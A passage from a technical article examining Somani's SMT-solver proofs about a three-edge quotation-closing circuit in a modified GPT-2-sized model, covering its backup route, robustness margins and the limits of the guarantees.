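The checks took 66.61 seconds in total, or about a twentieth of a second per prompt. They are fast because the verifier handles one concrete prompt at a time. The tokens determine where the program head attends. Exact arithmetic with fractions then determines whether each LeakyReLU's input is positive or negative, so each LeakyReLU becomes multiplication by a known number. The rest of the circuit then gives an exact value for each of the two logits, and the solver only has to compare them. On eight of the prompts, Somani confirmed that this shortcut gives the same results as encoding the whole circuit at once.

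The three edges in this circuit can't be compared directly with the nine in the weight-sparse quote circuit, because an edge there is a single weight, while an edge here connects whole components. In a model of this size, MLP 0 alone has about 4.7 million weights. Somani's proof covers what MLP 0 does on the 1,280 prompts but doesn't explain how it does it.

The edge necessity result is weaker than it may seem. The circuit is a chain, so deleting any edge cuts the only route from the prompt's tokens through MLP 0 to the answer. The broken circuit would probably give the same answer on every prompt, which would be wrong on half of them if the list has equal numbers of each prompt type. That would explain why deleting any of the three edges causes errors on exactly 640 prompts.

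### The backup route

Somani also removed both program heads he had installed and ran the rest of the model. It still chose the right quotation mark on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, or 98 per cent. The model therefore has another way to close quotes.

The frozen parameters already contained this backup route before the program heads were adjusted. By the equation above, the model without its program heads gives the same output before and after the adjustment, so it would have got the same 1,256 prompts right beforehand. The work on GPT-2 small could not reach as definite a conclusion about where its backup name movers came from.

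The program heads seem to matter much more inside the circuit than in the whole model. Deleting the edge from the program head to the logits changes the circuit's decision on 640 prompts, but removing both program heads from the whole model causes only 24 mistakes. Somani defines edge necessity only relative to the circuit, with everything else set to zero, and doesn't claim that the model has no redundant mechanisms.

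As with the backup heads in GPT-2 small, this redundancy matters mostly for negative claims. A proof about the three-edge circuit would establish nothing about the 98 per cent of cases that the other route can handle alone.

The backup route also makes it unclear how the proof applies to the whole model. On the 24 prompts that the backup gets wrong, it may push towards the wrong quotation mark while the program heads push towards the right one. The proof sets the backup to zero, so it doesn't establish which push is stronger. Running the whole model on those prompts would show which one wins.

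### What the proof adds to running 1,280 prompts

A computer can run a GPT-2-sized model on 1,280 prompts in seconds, and Somani acknowledges that trying every input is enough to establish agreement on a finite list. He says the solver's agreement result mainly checks that he extracted and encoded the circuit correctly. In his view, the solver adds a search for prompts that show each edge is necessary, and a robustness claim that covers a continuous range of disturbances, which can't be tested one by one.

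The robustness claim adds to the result because it covers infinitely many vectors for each prompt, but once the margin is known, the final proof needs only one division per prompt to establish it. The edge necessity check amounts to running three damaged circuits on the same list. A short program using exact fractions could do all of this without a solver, so the July result is better evidence for Somani's method of constructing circuits than for the usefulness of SMT solvers at this scale.

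A solver is more useful when it searches a set of inputs instead of checking them one at a time. In the May version, for example, Somani trained a small network to imitate a quote circuit, then looked for a simple program that explained it. The best candidate agreed with the circuit on all the example data. The solver then searched a larger set of short sequences and found that the two disagreed on `!"!`. The program chose a double quotation mark, while the circuit chose a single one, even though the only quotation mark in the text was double. None of the programs that Somani's search allowed matched the circuit everywhere. For the bracket task, the solver did prove that a simple program matched.

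The exact arithmetic is a smaller advantage, because Somani's proofs are about an exported version of the circuit that uses exact fractions, while the running model rounds its numbers. The robustness result could help extend the proofs to the running circuit. Its decisions would match if someone proved that rounding changes each coordinate of the final residual stream by much less than 0.015 and that the last step adds little error. Somani compares the two versions by testing them, which is enough for a finite list of inputs.

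The proof's length grows with the number of prompts, whereas Gross and colleagues' cubic proof covered 16.8 million inputs with 87,360 cases. The quote circuit may allow a similar saving, because MLP 0's output at a position depends only on the token there and the position's number. If the program head always selects the opening quotation mark and nothing else, the answer depends only on that token and its position. GPT-2 accepts texts of up to 1,024 tokens, so about 2,000 cases would cover every text it accepts with one opening mark of either type (and somewhat more if we count tokens that combine a quotation mark with other characters).

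Somani doesn't claim anything this broad. He keeps a counterexample from outside the list of prompts to show where the guarantee stops. A larger proof would need an exact description of the texts on which the program head selects the right token, to serve as the contract's assumption.

### What stands between this circuit and a module

The guarantee covers only the order of two logits. If the double quotation mark has a logit of 5, the single quotation mark 3 and a comma 9, the check passes, but the model would output a comma. A contract for closing strings correctly would need to bound the logit of every token in the vocabulary. The same kind of radius calculation would work with 50,256 competing tokens instead of one, but there is no reason to expect the three-edge circuit to rank unrelated tokens correctly when the rest of the model is set to zero.

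Somani also changed the model in five ways before the proof. He replaced its softmax and activation function, removed normalisation, installed program heads, and adjusted them. The proof therefore doesn't apply to GPT-2, although someone could use the altered model instead. They would also want to measure the effect on other tasks, because a program head replaces the original head on all text, including text without quotation marks.

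The verified circuit has not been combined with a second one, and its guarantees would help little in proofs about such a combination. All four properties describe the final decision, not the vector that the program head writes, so a proof about a later component can't assume anything about that vector. Even if a second circuit shared only the final residual stream, its disturbance would have to stay within the quote circuit's tolerance.

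On the most delicate prompt, the decision can flip once every coordinate moves by only 0.01515 in the worst direction. A random disturbance in a 768-dimensional stream would need to be about 28 times larger, or 0.42 per coordinate, for its typical effect to match the margin, assuming the entries of $u_y - u_t$ are about equal in size. Bounding how much the second circuit can change the difference between the two quotation marks' logits would probably allow a stronger proof, because only that difference affects the decision.

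The circuits can also interact before the final residual stream. In the running model, the program head reads everything that earlier components wrote at the position it selects, but the proof includes only MLP 0's output there. If an earlier head in a bracket circuit wrote to that position, the program head would copy part of that head's output into the quote decision. The contract would need to limit that input as well, because the robustness radius covers only the final residual stream.
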